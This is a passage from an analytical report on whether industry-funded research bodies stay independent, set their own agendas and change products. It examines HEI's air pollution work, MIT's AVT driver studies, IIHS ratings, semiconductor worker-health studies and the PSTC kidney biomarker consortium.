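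- In the Six Cities data, allowing for the general fall in particle levels during the study reduced the link substantially, though it remained statistically significant.
- In the ACS data, cities near each other had similar pollution and similar death rates. Methods that allowed for this reduced the estimated effect, although the reviewers warned that they may have corrected too much.
- Adding sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel, also reduced it.

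The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. People without a high school education also seemed to face a higher risk from fine particles than people with more schooling, which the original papers had not reported.

The report is good evidence of HEI's independence. It largely confirmed the case for rules that many in industry opposed, at a time when 28 vehicle and engine makers were supplying about half of HEI's money. HEI has continued to publish such findings. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reported that an extended analysis of the ACS data suggested much higher death rates from heart disease than researchers had thought. Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study in which national exhaust rules had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local measures against traffic jams had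 done little.

The companies did not leave together afterwards. The annual report still lists 19 vehicle and engine makers, including Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen. The number has fallen from 28, partly because of mergers. The remaining companies' continued membership seems at first to contradict the prediction that members will leave a lab whose findings hurt all of them.

But HEI is an unusual case. The companies had a legal duty to look into the health effects of emissions, so they would have needed such research even if they had left HEI. Fine particles also come from power stations and many other sources, so vehicle makers bear only part of the cost of stricter limits. And because HEI also received public money, it would have lost only about half its core budget if every company had left.

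HEI's effect on policy is harder to establish. The reanalysis came three years after the 1997 limits, so it can't have caused them, but it more plausibly made them harder to overturn. The argument about data continued. In August 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed EPA for the records behind the same two studies. Some critics wanted to run their own analyses and would not accept one by a trusted team instead.

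HEI can also seem to take sides. Greenbaum said in 2022 that it takes no policy positions because, if it did, people might suspect that its later findings served to defend them. In February 2024, when EPA tightened the fine-particle limit, HEI published a statement headed "Robust scientific evidence supports EPA's new air quality standard". HEI could defend this as a description of the evidence, but a company that opposed the new limit would probably read it as an endorsement.

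### When the government is the unreliable sponsor

EPA is by far HEI's largest single funder, though discussion of HEI's independence usually concerns the carmakers. In 2011, EPA awarded HEI $25 million over five years (Environmental Protection, *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality*, 2011). It gave the same amount for 2015 to 2020 (EPA, *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*) and again for April 2020 to March 2025 (EPA, *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*).

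The next grant was 40% smaller. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists $15 million for September 2025 to August 2030. By those dates, it started five months after the previous grant ended. If the companies continue to match EPA's money, their share could fall by the same proportion, although HEI can look for other sponsors. Its global programme already has money from the World Bank, UNICEF and philanthropies.

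The database lists the full $15 million as committed, so the grant doesn't depend directly on EPA's budget each year. Congress gave the agency $8.82 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026), but that total isn't a measure of how much EPA values HEI.

EPA has also become less eager to use health research. It closed its laboratory for studying how air pollution affects people and proposed deep cuts to its research staff (Wittenberg, 2025, *RFK Jr. Wants More Air Pollution Research*). The agency will also stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). HEI may become a more important source of evidence, but EPA, its most important audience, may use less of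 that evidence.

A lab that gets half its budget from one funder, as HEI does from EPA, faces most of its funding risk from that funder. If 28 companies split the other half and each funder, including EPA, independently has a 10% chance of leaving, the standard deviation of the loss is about 15% of income. It would be about 3% if EPA could not leave. Public money protects HEI if carmakers withdraw, but it also exposes HEI to a change of government.

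### Members only: the AVT Consortium

MIT says its AgeLab founded the AVT consortium in 2015, though Autobody News' *MIT AVT Consortium Urges Shift to Data-Driven Vehicle Safety* gives 2014. The consortium has more than 25 member organisations, including carmakers, parts suppliers, insurers and consumer research groups. The members pay for researchers to record ordinary people driving cars with features such as lane centring and adaptive cruise control. The recordings cover the driver and the car, so researchers can see where the driver was looking while the system was steering.

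Few outsiders could collect such data. A carmaker can log what its own system does, but AVT can compare drivers' behaviour across brands. It has gathered hundreds of terabytes over ten years.

MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025) reports that by its tenth anniversary the AVT consortium had discussed research with members, supported their "strategic and policy initiatives" and "published select outcomes". HEI, by contrast, publishes all its results, including findings of no effect. AVT members can apparently learn things that the public does not, which may be reasonable for a product comparison but is worrying if the research concerns a hazard.

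MIT's account describes the consortium's members and data much more fully than its rules for choosing studies, but the consortium's stated aim gives some idea of the agenda. According to MIT's *Building an understanding of how drivers interact with emerging vehicle technologies* (2024), researchers compare the benefits of different makers' systems to identify their "most promising attributes", so that designs can improve faster. Researchers with that aim would naturally ask which lane-centring system works best, but they might not ask whether carmakers should sell lane centring at all without a camera watching the driver.

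Insurers and consumer groups may widen the agenda, since neither profits from selling the systems. AVT's leaders also criticise the industry in public. Bryan Reimer, its founder, has described systems that drive themselves but require a human to take over in difficulty as "an engineer's dream and a plaintiff attorney's next yacht". At the anniversary event, a panel on repairs warned that moving to such systems would be premature until today's simpler ones worked reliably. Conference remarks are less risky to make than published findings, but these make it hard to believe that members control what the researchers say.

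### Two MIT studies of Tesla Autopilot

In 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT released *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, which used AVT recordings of Tesla owners. These owners used Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed, for about 35% of their miles. The researchers examined nearly 19,000 times when Autopilot was switched off, many in tricky situations such as on badly marked roads. They concluded that drivers remained alert enough to take over when they needed to.

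That conclusion was surprising, because decades of research had found that people become inattentive when they monitor a machine that rarely fails. It was also convenient for Tesla. Fridman and colleagues had released the study without peer review, and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor then at Duke University who studies how people work with automation, called it deeply flawed.

The choice of events is also a problem, because drivers usually switch Autopilot off when they have noticed something, so a sample of these moments contains many hazards they spotted and few they missed. Crashes are so rare that a small group of drivers could go years without one even if they were dangerously inattentive. People who buy an expensive new car and agree to have cameras in it may also be more careful than later owners.

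Morando, Gershon and colleagues, a second MIT team, studied the same issue in the peer-reviewed 2021 paper *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*. They measured where drivers looked just before and after switching Autopilot off, on 290 occasions. With Autopilot on, drivers looked at the road less and spent more time looking at things unrelated to driving. They did not make up for this with longer looks ahead.

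The two studies' findings could both be true, since a driver could look away often and still take over in time on nearly every occasion. But the later study is the better guide to how closely drivers watch the road, because it measured attention directly, while the earlier one inferred it from successful takeovers. Neither study measured how much Autopilot changes the risk of a crash.

Reimer and Bruce Mehler worked on both papers. To AVT's credit, its own staff published a less flattering result from the same programme two years later. But that result concerned only one company's product. Publishing a finding that every member's system makes drivers dangerously inattentive would be a much harder test of independence.

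### Did AVT's findings become norms?

The clearest path from MIT's research to a written norm began with a single-company collaboration rather than the consortium. MIT (2025) describes a project with Toyota's safety research centre on how drivers and pedestrians communicate through movement, for example when a car slows to let someone cross. According to a Toyota scientist, an international (ISO) standard on how automated vehicles should communicate includes the idea as a best practice. This example meets the track-record test better than most from university labs.

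Toyota also credits AVT with helping it study lane centring and adaptive cruise control in everyday use. The company is a founding member and continuing sponsor of AVT, so it has reasons to praise it. Toyota names no feature that it changed because of an AVT result.

In December 2023, after the Autopilot research came out, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the US to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive. The recall would probably have happened without the study of drivers' glances. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened the investigation that led to the recall in August 2021, at about the time the study appeared, because Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles.

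### Bodies that write the norms themselves

Some industry groups start by writing safety principles instead of doing research. SAE International, an engineering society that publishes vehicle standards, set up the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) in 2019 with Ford, General Motors and Toyota. According to METRO Magazine, the founders wanted its principles to inform and speed up industry standards. AVSC says its documents cover subjects such as test-driver training, data collection and how driverless cars should deal with emergency services.

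The consortium's first best practice, from November 2019, covered how companies should select, train and supervise the safety drivers who sit in automated test cars ready to take over. This was urgent because an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was looking away from the road. SAE already had its own guidance on road testing, J3018, and issued a new version in December 2020. The consortium's work probably fed into the revision, given the timing and the shared parent organisation, but this evidence doesn't show which parts would have been different without it.

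Arizona set up the Institute of Automated Mobility in the same year as the Tempe crash. It brought together the state's three public universities, state agencies and companies, with Intel as the first company partner. *Driving Safety Performance Assessment Metrics for ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, a 2020 paper by Jeffrey Wishart and colleagues, proposes measurements for judging how safely an automated vehicle drives, including a count of how often it comes closer than a defined safe distance to another road user.

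An SAE task force that Wishart led then used these measurements as a basis for J3237, a recommended practice on safety metrics. The research is easy to trace from the university-industry group to the standards committee, partly because Wishart was involved in both. That overlap makes it more likely that the committee understood the research, but less likely that it looked hard for alternatives.

Some of the institute's distance measurements build on a safety model from Mobileye, which Intel owned. The model is public and other researchers have found it useful. But Intel had an interest in a measure of safety that matched the way its subsidiary designed cars, and a rival with a different approach might want a different measure. An independent lab hosting such work should ensure that the people comparing the measurements don't all come from institutions with a stake in one of them.

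Recommended practices of this kind are voluntary, but being able to claim that it followed the SAE document can help a company in court or in state permitting.

### Paid for by another industry: IIHS

Car insurers have paid for IIHS since 1959. Carmakers provide none of its core funding, so they can't punish a bad rating by cancelling a membership. Insurers benefit financially when fewer people crash, so they have a reason to want accurate ratings.

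IIHS has drawn on MIT's research. In a study published in 2021, its researchers and members of the AVT team lent 20 Massachusetts drivers a car each for about a month. Some drove a Volvo with a system that steers and controls speed, and others drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control only. Drivers using the Volvo's system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, after a month than at the start. The sample was small, but a month of observation can reveal habits that a short test drive would miss.

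IIHS then addressed this general concern by announcing, in January 2022, ratings for the safeguards on partial automation systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. To earn the top rating, a system must check both where drivers are looking and whether their hands are on the wheel or ready to take it. It must give increasingly urgent warnings, then slow the car and call for help if the driver doesn't respond. It also should not operate if the driver isn't wearing a seat belt.

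IIHS released its first results in March 2024. It tested 14 systems and rated none as good. One, from Lexus, was acceptable, and two, from General Motors and Nissan, were marginal. The other 11 were poor, including systems from BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo. Each safeguard worked well in at least one system, so the standard was demanding but technically achievable. IIHS thought software updates could fix many of the failures.

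Carmakers' responses varied. BMW respected the institute's effort but disagreed about how systems should monitor drivers, and its own tests found no clear advantage in using a camera with one of the systems. Ford disputed its rating but promised to consider the feedback. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, said it takes IIHS ratings into account when it sets its own safety standards.

BMW's objection has some merit. The ratings measure whether a car has safeguards that experts expect to work, and IIHS did not have crash data linking a better rating to fewer injuries. Drivers can also adapt to safeguards. In a later IIHS study with MIT, 14 people drove Teslas for a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. They learned to respond just enough to stop the warnings from escalating.

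A rating can change products without any law, because buyers read it and carmakers advertise it. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the driver's-side front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars tested earned a good or acceptable rating, and carmakers then strengthened many models. In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers had clearly responded to the original test, but in some cases they had protected only the side IIHS tested.

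IIHS has also acted as a convener. In 2016 it and NHTSA secured promises from 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. By the end of 2023 all 20 had kept the promise for lighter vehicles. According to MIT, the head of the carmakers' trade association praised the promise at AVT's anniversary event as a way to achieve something important "ahead of regulation".

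Consumer advocates had objected that a voluntary promise would delay a stronger rule. Carmakers did promise much weaker braking performance than NHTSA required in its 2024 regulation, which takes effect in 2029. But millions of cars had the brakes years earlier than they would have under a rule with that timetable. The pledge is still the best example here of a convener changing what companies sell.

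Funding from insurers replaces carmakers' influence over the research agenda with the insurers' own. IIHS supports speed and red-light cameras, and some motorists' groups suspect that insurers like the cameras because they can use tickets to justify higher premiums. Insurers would also have little reason to pay for research into whether their own pricing or repair decisions make roads less safe.

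### How the designs perform on the three tests

| | HEI | AVT | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Strong towards carmakers, weaker towards the government that pays half | Unproven on findings that hurt all members | Strong towards carmakers, untested towards insurers |
| Agenda-setting | Sponsors advise, outside scientists choose | Aims mostly at improving members' products | Insurers' concerns come first |
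| Track record | Strengthened the evidence behind particle limits | Contributed to research that others used | Ratings and a pledge changed cars |

IIHS and HEI differ in what they publish as well as in how they are funded. IIHS publishes scores that buyers can use, whereas HEI deliberately provides only evidence and leaves the decision to regulators. IIHS might have less influence if it published only journal articles, whoever paid for them.

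The month-long driving studies also suggest that a members-only lab doesn't have to do everything itself. MIT had the equipment and experience to record what drivers do, and IIHS could publish poor ratings without asking the carmakers that help pay for AVT. A consortium-funded lab's membership agreement could give an outside body the right to use the lab's data and publish its own findings. Members would probably resist, since they would be paying for evidence that someone else could use against them. Whether they signed anyway would be a fair measure of how much they wanted a neutral host.

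## Case record in semiconductors: joint research and the health of chip workers

Around 1990, US chipmakers paid university researchers to study whether work in their factories caused miscarriages, and let them publish the results. Every company stood to lose if the researchers found that it did. The industry had recently learned to cooperate through a consortium called SEMATECH, but on a subject that was much less risky for the companies.

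### What made rivals cooperate

Fourteen leading US chipmakers formed SEMATECH in 1987 because they were losing market share, mainly to Japanese companies. A 1984 law had already reduced the legal risk of joint research. The US government gave SEMATECH $100 million a year, about half its budget, but the members chose what it worked on. They were reluctant to show each other how they made their chips, so SEMATECH concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought from the same suppliers, which put fewer of their secrets at risk.

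Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, used company accounts to test two explanations of what SEMATECH did. The consortium might have committed its members to do more of the research that companies have little reason to pay for because rivals can easily copy it, which would raise members' research spending. Or it might have let members split the cost of work that each would have done anyway, which would lower their spending.

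Members' spending fell relative to their sales, which fits cost-sharing better. But *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later National Academies reassessment, describes the fall as small and only marginally significant. In 1992 GAO had concluded that SEMATECH showed a consortium could help improve an industry's technological position. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* presents Irwin and Klenow's work as a rebuttal. Both findings could be right, since companies can improve their technology while spending less, but the subsidy would then be harder to justify.

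SEMATECH tested cooperation rather than safety. If it mainly saved members money on research they already wanted, it is weak evidence of whether rivals will pay for research that none of them wants. A study of whether their factories harm workers is closer to the research that none of them wants.

### The miscarriage study at UC Davis

The first warning came from a 1988 study of a single Digital Equipment factory. Pastides and colleagues reported that women who worked in its fabrication rooms, or "fabs", where workers turn silicon wafers into chips, miscarried about twice as often as other women at the company. The study included only 34 pregnancies among production workers, so the high rate was based on about 12 miscarriages. The researchers also relied on women's memories and knew little about which chemicals each woman had handled.

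The industry's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), responded to the result by paying for a much larger study. *The Semiconductor Health Study*, by Gold, Eskenazi and colleagues, reports that the industry first funded a panel of academic and government scientists. The panel wrote the call for proposals, reviewed the bids and advised the researchers during the work. The winning team came from the University of California, Davis, with colleagues at Berkeley and the University of Massachusetts. UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips* gives the cost as $3.8 million over three years.

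The panel made it harder for companies to pick a friendly team, much as outside committees do at the Health Effects Institute. But the industry paid for both the panel and the study, with no matching public money.

The team reported its results in 1992 and published them in a journal three years later. Schenker, Gold and colleagues (1995), in *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work*, describe two separate tests of the link with miscarriage:

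- **Past pregnancies.** The researchers screened 6,088 current and former employees of 14 companies by telephone. They then interviewed 904 women who had been pregnant while working there between 1986 and 1989, and checked reported miscarriages against medical records.
- **New pregnancies.** At five companies, 403 women kept diaries and froze a urine sample every morning, for up to six months. Hormone tests on the samples could detect a pregnancy, and its loss, before a woman knew about either.

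The urine tests made up for the interviews' partial dependence on memory, but they found only 53 conceptions, while the interviews covered many pregnancies.

The researchers also needed to know what each woman had been exposed to, and they relied partly on the companies for this. Company safety staff filled in notebooks about past practices, and companies made the first lists of who had worked in a fab. But the researchers visited every operating fab, questioned the women about their tasks and made the final classification themselves, so a company would have found it hard to hide a dangerous job by mislabelling it.

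### What the researchers found

In the interviews, fab workers were 1.43 times as likely to have miscarried as other employees, after adjustment for age, smoking and other factors (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.09). In the urine study, 63% of fab workers' pregnancies ended in miscarriage, compared with about 46% among other workers. Both rates are high because the tests caught very early losses that women usually don't notice. The adjusted relative risk in the urine study was 1.25 (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.76).

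Neither result rules out chance. Comparing women who did different jobs inside the fab gives stronger evidence. Some worked with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuit patterns on wafers. Its solvents were mainly ethylene glycol ethers. Women with higher exposure to photoresist chemicals had 2.18 times the risk of miscarriage of women outside the fab (interval 1.30 to 3.40). Of the 33 women with the highest exposure to glycol ethers and two related solvents, ten miscarried.

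The 196 women who worked in fabs without exposure to photoresist chemicals or to a fluoride mixture used for etching had a relative risk of 0.98, so fab work itself did not seem dangerous.

Schenker and colleagues concluded that glycol ethers probably caused miscarriages. The same chemicals had killed embryos in several animal species, which makes a coincidence less likely. But women who handled one photoresist solvent usually handled the others too, so the researchers could not fully separate their effects. Airborne levels were also far below legal limits. The researchers suspected that the chemicals had entered through the skin, for example when women cleaned up spills, and air measurements would have missed this.

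Two other results are harder to interpret. In the interviews, women exposed to fluoride had 1.79 times the risk of miscarriage, but the urine study did not support the link. Women who said their work had been extremely stressful had 2.18 times the risk, about the same as for photoresist, though women who miscarried may remember that time as more stressful.

UC Davis overstated one of the paper's findings in its announcement, saying that fab workers' odds of becoming pregnant had fallen by about half. The paper's adjusted estimates of the reduction ranged from 32% to 44%, and none was statistically significant. The overstatement made the university's funders look worse than the evidence justified.

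Schenker and colleagues suggested that the SIA's advisory panel could be a model for other industry-funded research. The industry had funded them and they were thanking it at the time, so their praise needs support from other sources. Richard Clapp, an environmental health professor at Boston University, also found the study convincing. He attributed its quality to public concern, an outstanding team and adequate funding, and called those conditions unusual.

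### IBM's separate study

IBM paid Johns Hopkins University to study its own workers instead of joining the SIA project. According to TechYes, a news website, IBM believed that it took more precautions than its peers. Its results turned out to be very similar, as these figures from Schenker and colleagues show:

| | Digital Equipment | SIA and UC Davis | IBM and Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies studied | 1 | 14 | 1 |
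| Relative risk in past pregnancies | 1.98 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| Relative risk in new pregnancies | Not studied | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| Relative risk with high exposure to photoresist solvents | Not studied | 2.18 | 2.3 |

IBM's figures for past and new pregnancies are odds ratios, which tend to exaggerate relative risks when an outcome is common. Its figure for high exposure is a relative risk, but it is not adjusted for age, smoking or other factors. Its study of past pregnancies reached only 25% of former employees, compared with 67% of current ones. If women left after a miscarriage, the study would have missed many of them.

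Even so, two university teams working for different funders found a similar pattern in different groups of workers. A company that had blamed the first result on conditions at Digital Equipment would have struggled to explain away all three results. There is also no sign that joint funding made the Davis team more cautious than researchers paid by one company.

The Davis study is a rare example of researchers publishing a finding that hurt every company paying for the work. The companies had commissioned a single study, so the team did not depend on them to renew a membership each year. This reduced the risk from funders leaving, which should otherwise be greatest when a finding hurts all of them. Acting on the finding was also fairly cheap, because manufacturers could switch to other solvents. Propylene glycol ethers, for example, had proved less toxic in animals, and the Davis team found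 no sign that more exposure to them meant more miscarriages.

### From the finding to the factory

After the results came out, US chipmakers promised to phase out ethylene glycol ethers. *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015) cites a 1998 review for its statement that the industry has done so, which would mean the change took about six years at most. That is quick compared with the nine years between the US workplace-safety institute's published warning about glycol ethers in 1983 and the Davis results.

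The study therefore does well on the track-record test, because an outsider can trace a link from its finding about a chemical to a promise to stop using that chemical. The university team can't take all the credit, because IBM's results supported the same conclusion at about the same time. Animal evidence might eventually have led to a change without either study, though it had not done so in nine years.

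The promise was voluntary and came from US companies, while much of the world's chip production was moving to Asia. *Prolonged Time to Pregnancy in Female Workers Exposed to Ethylene Glycol Ethers* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2002) covers 292 pregnancies between 1990 and 1997 among women at a Taiwanese chip plant. In any given month, women exposed to glycol ethers were about 41% less likely to conceive than unexposed women (interval 6% to 63%). Miscarriages were slightly less common among fab workers than among others at the plant. Only 28 of the pregnancies involved exposure, and some of those may have begun before the American results came out, so the study doesn't show how long the plant kept using the chemicals afterwards.

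Kim, Kim and Lim compared health insurance claims filed from 2008 to 2012 by women at South Korea's three largest microelectronics companies with those of other women. Women in their twenties at these companies sought treatment for miscarriage 1.37 times as often as bank employees of the same age, and 1.40 times as often as all working women. The claims didn't record who was pregnant, so part of the difference could be because more of the microelectronics workers became pregnant. The claims also didn't record what anyone had handled at work, and the researchers weren't sure whether Korean plants still used ethylene glycol ethers.

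A later study had better data on pregnancies and found less evidence of harm. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2017) surveyed women at two Korean chip plants about 4,037 pregnancies for *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*. Overall, neither fab workers nor chip-packaging workers had a significantly higher risk of miscarriage than office workers. In pregnancies up to 2008, packaging workers had about twice the odds of miscarriage (odds ratio 2.21, confidence interval 1.01 to 4.81), which may reflect older working conditions or chance. The survey left out women who had already quit.

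*Biological Assessment of Potential Exposure to Occupational Substances in Current Semiconductor Workers*, a 2022 Korean study, lists one ethylene glycol ether as a suspected past exposure in the photoresist process. A suspected exposure is weaker evidence than a measured one, but it suggests that the American promise did not resolve the problem elsewhere. A trade association can quickly warn its own members, but foreign competitors and their suppliers have made no promise to it.

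The scientific evidence has also become more mixed. Kim, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion*, combined six studies of women who worked between about 1980 and 1993, and found that fab workers had 1.29 times the usual risk of miscarriage (interval 1.05 to 1.57). For glycol ethers, the combined figure was 1.43, but this could be due to chance (0.95 to 2.16). Studies that followed groups of workers found a clear link, while smaller studies that started from women who had miscarried found none. Chen and colleagues cite a British government investigation that also found no increased risk. The industry-funded studies were among those reporting more harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if funding had biased the results.

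### The dispute over cancer

The industry took much longer to study cancer. In 1999 the SIA created a scientific advisory committee to review existing evidence on cancer among fab workers. The SIA took almost a year to name the six members, and DeSorbo reported criticism of the delay in the trade press. The SIA blamed scheduling and the need for several kinds of expertise. David Wegman, an occupational health researcher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, chaired the committee.

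The committee was formally independent, but Dunn writes in *SIA's cancer data review should move quickly* that it had to work with an SIA committee on which every member company had a representative. Some contact was unavoidable because the companies held the employment records, but it also gave them a chance to influence which records the scientists saw and how soon.

After an 18-month review, the scientists said they needed more research before anyone could rule out an increased risk. EHS Today's *Semiconductor Industry Responds to Report on Cancer Risk* summed up their answer as no, maybe and "who knows?" They were right not to treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety.

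The SIA then asked for bids for a full study. The Register's *Chip biz to fund independent cancer study* (2004) reported that the SIA hoped the study would end claims that fabs were hazardous. That was the reporter's wording, and the SIA's own announcements described the question as open. Vanderbilt University won the contract in August 2005, six years after the SIA set up the committee. Member companies paid for the study, according to the SIA's *SIA Selects Vanderbilt University to Conduct Chip Industry Worker Health Study* (2005).

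The Vanderbilt team studied 100,081 people who had worked for US chip companies between 1968 and 2002 and found no increased risk of cancer among fab workers, according to Reliable Plant's *Study shows no increased cancer risk for semiconductor industry workers*. The study was large enough to detect even a modest rise in common cancers.

The study was less suited to finding a risk that takes decades to appear. Only 14,280 of the workers, about one in seven, had started before 1983, when workers handled more chemicals by hand. The study also counted only deaths, so it missed people who survived cancer. Employed people are healthier on average than the general population, which can hide a risk at work, although the comparison with other chip workers partly addressed this.

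Critics in occupational health also argued that companies had too much control over the records and the money, and that the industry could use years of study as a reason not to act. Former workers were by then suing chipmakers over cancer, so a reassuring result would help the companies in court. The delay is well documented, but it is not evidence that the Vanderbilt researchers were wrong.

Other evidence doesn't resolve the dispute. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, lists a study of 1,807 workers at a British chip factory. Men had 30% more cancers than expected and women 6% fewer, but both differences could be due to chance. In South Korea, a court ruled in 2011 that chip work had contributed to a worker's leukaemia, and the authorities later accepted 18 more cases of leukaemia, other blood diseases and cancers as work-related. But courts and compensation boards can accept a claim on weaker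 evidence than a scientist would need.

The contrast with the miscarriage research is partly due to how soon each condition appears after exposure. A miscarriage happens within months, so researchers can link it to a current job and a particular solvent. By the time a cancer appears, the factory may have replaced its chemicals several times.

The Davis study was also more credible because its result went against the companies that paid for it. People have more reason to question a result that suits the funder, even if the work is just as good. The SIA could have answered some of the doubts by letting a second team reanalyse the Vanderbilt data, as the Health Effects Institute did with two disputed pollution studies.

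### Cleaner factories and PFAS

In 1996 a centre for environmentally benign semiconductor manufacturing opened at the University of Arizona, with MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as partners. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, through which chip companies jointly fund university research, shared the cost with NSF. The centre has looked for ways to make chips with less water and energy and fewer hazardous chemicals.

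This kind of mixed funding in a consortium-funded lab suits questions on which companies and the public largely agree. Reusing water, for example, also saves a factory money. Chip companies can also tell researchers which replacements would work on a production line, which an outsider might take years to learn. But it was not the job of the centre's engineers to find out whether existing factories had made anyone ill, and a lab can do useful safety work for decades without studying the questions its members least want answered.

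The industry's current chemical problem is PFAS, a large family of long-lasting substances, some of which are linked to cancer. Chipmaking is a major source of PFAS, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Rush for More AI Chips Has a 'Forever Chemicals' Problem* (2025), and demand for AI chips is making the problem more urgent. Photoresists often contain PFAS, so the same step that exposed workers to glycol ethers is again under scrutiny.

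Chipmakers and their suppliers responded by forming the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, which the SIA organises. The consortium collects technical information on where factories use PFAS and whether anything could replace them, and it argues in its papers that some replacements would take many years. The argument is plausible. Isaacs (2026), testifying to the US Senate for the SIA, explained that a chip can need hundreds of patterned layers and that manufacturers design equipment around particular chemicals. Changing one substance may therefore mean changing the machines.

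The consortium is not a university lab, and its members would bear the cost if regulators banned the chemicals quickly. They also know far more than any regulator about which uses are essential, so they could exaggerate how hard the chemicals are to replace with little risk of being contradicted. An outside panel like the one that oversaw the miscarriage study could commission independent tests of possible replacements. It could also investigate how much PFAS gets into workers' blood. The consortium has less reason to do so because it was formed to document the industry's need for these chemicals.

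## Case record in medicines: shared safety data and who chooses the questions

Regulators have little means of checking the technical evidence that the chipmakers' PFAS consortium collects. Drug companies have pooled safety data under much closer scrutiny in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC), run by the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a US non-profit. US and European regulators examined the PSTC's results before accepting them.

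Two other arrangements put less pressure on the companies. A consortium-funded lab at MIT collected confidential reports of viruses in drug factories, and Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) spent public money on an agenda that drug companies largely wrote.

### Pooling tests for kidney damage

Companies test a new drug on animals before giving it to people. If it damages rats' kidneys, they need a way to notice the same damage in human volunteers, whose kidneys they can't examine under a microscope. For decades they relied on two blood tests, serum creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN). *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015) reports that creatinine responds slowly even when the injury is severe.

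According to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* page, several companies had developed newer tests, but their methods differed and regulators didn't know which to prefer. The consortium was meant to settle on tests that regulators would accept. Its funding comes from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grant, membership fees, and research that members do at their own expense.

Merck and Novartis did most of the early work. They identified urine markers, substances whose levels change when the kidney is injured, and shared their findings with the other members. PSTC had scientists from 16 companies at the time, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The group considered 22 markers and submitted seven to the regulators.

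Researchers gave rats drugs known to harm the kidneys, such as the cancer drug cisplatin, and collected their urine. Pathologists then graded slices of kidney from 0 (normal) to 5 (massive damage). To test for false alarms, researchers gave other rats substances that don't harm the kidneys.

The standard score for such a marker is the chance that a randomly chosen injured rat has a more abnormal reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one. A useless marker scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. EMA's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009), from the European Medicines Agency, gives these scores for Novartis's 19 studies:

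| Test | Damage to the kidney's tubules | Damage to its filters |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (existing test) | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| BUN (existing test) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KIM-1 | 0.89 | – |
| Clusterin | 0.85 | – |
| Total protein | – | 0.86 |
| β2-microglobulin | – | 0.89 |
| Cystatin C | – | 0.90 |

Merck tested the other two markers, albumin and trefoil factor-3. In its data, albumin outperformed both existing tests, while trefoil factor-3 only added information to them.

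Merck, Novartis and FDA's own laboratory ran 43 studies between them, but only two drugs were tested at all three sites, and KIM-1 was the only new marker that all three measured. The KIM-1 results agreed closely. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the level that signalled damage was 1.87 times normal at Novartis, 1.88 at Merck and 1.77 at FDA, even though Novartis used a different strain of rat.

### What the regulators added

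The consortium made its first submission in June 2007 and eight more by the end of November, many in response to reviewers' questions. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) presents FDA's side of the exchange.

Their main worry was that the pathologists had known which rats received which dose. This is normal in drug safety work because it helps pathologists spot subtle damage. In a test of a new marker, though, a pathologist who expects damage may find it in rats with high readings, making the marker look better than it is.

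FDA reviewers proposed that Merck and Novartis grade each other's slides. The consortium instead arranged for an outside pathologist to regrade 256 of them. The blinding was still incomplete because nobody had shuffled or relabelled the Novartis slides.

In 42% of cases, the outside pathologist disagreed with Novartis about whether a rat was injured. In FDA's tally of the grades, Novartis scored 57 rats as undamaged, and the outside pathologist found damage in 53 of them, nearly all of it slight. In the regraded Novartis studies, KIM-1's score fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while creatinine's fell from 0.66 to 0.62. KIM-1 was still clearly better, but its lead shrank by about a third. In the regraded Merck studies, albumin's advantage over the existing tests disappeared.

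The two sides also disagreed about which rats to count. The consortium wanted to leave out rats that had received a harmful drug but showed no visible damage. It argued that a raised marker in such a rat might be an early sign of injury, or that the injury might lie outside the single slice of one kidney that was examined. Both explanations are plausible, but leaving these rats out would also hide false alarms. Blank and colleagues preferred the analysis that included them.

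The reviewers then asked whether the new markers worked only when the damage was severe. Merck and Novartis recalculated the scores for milder injuries, and most of the markers still did better than the existing tests.

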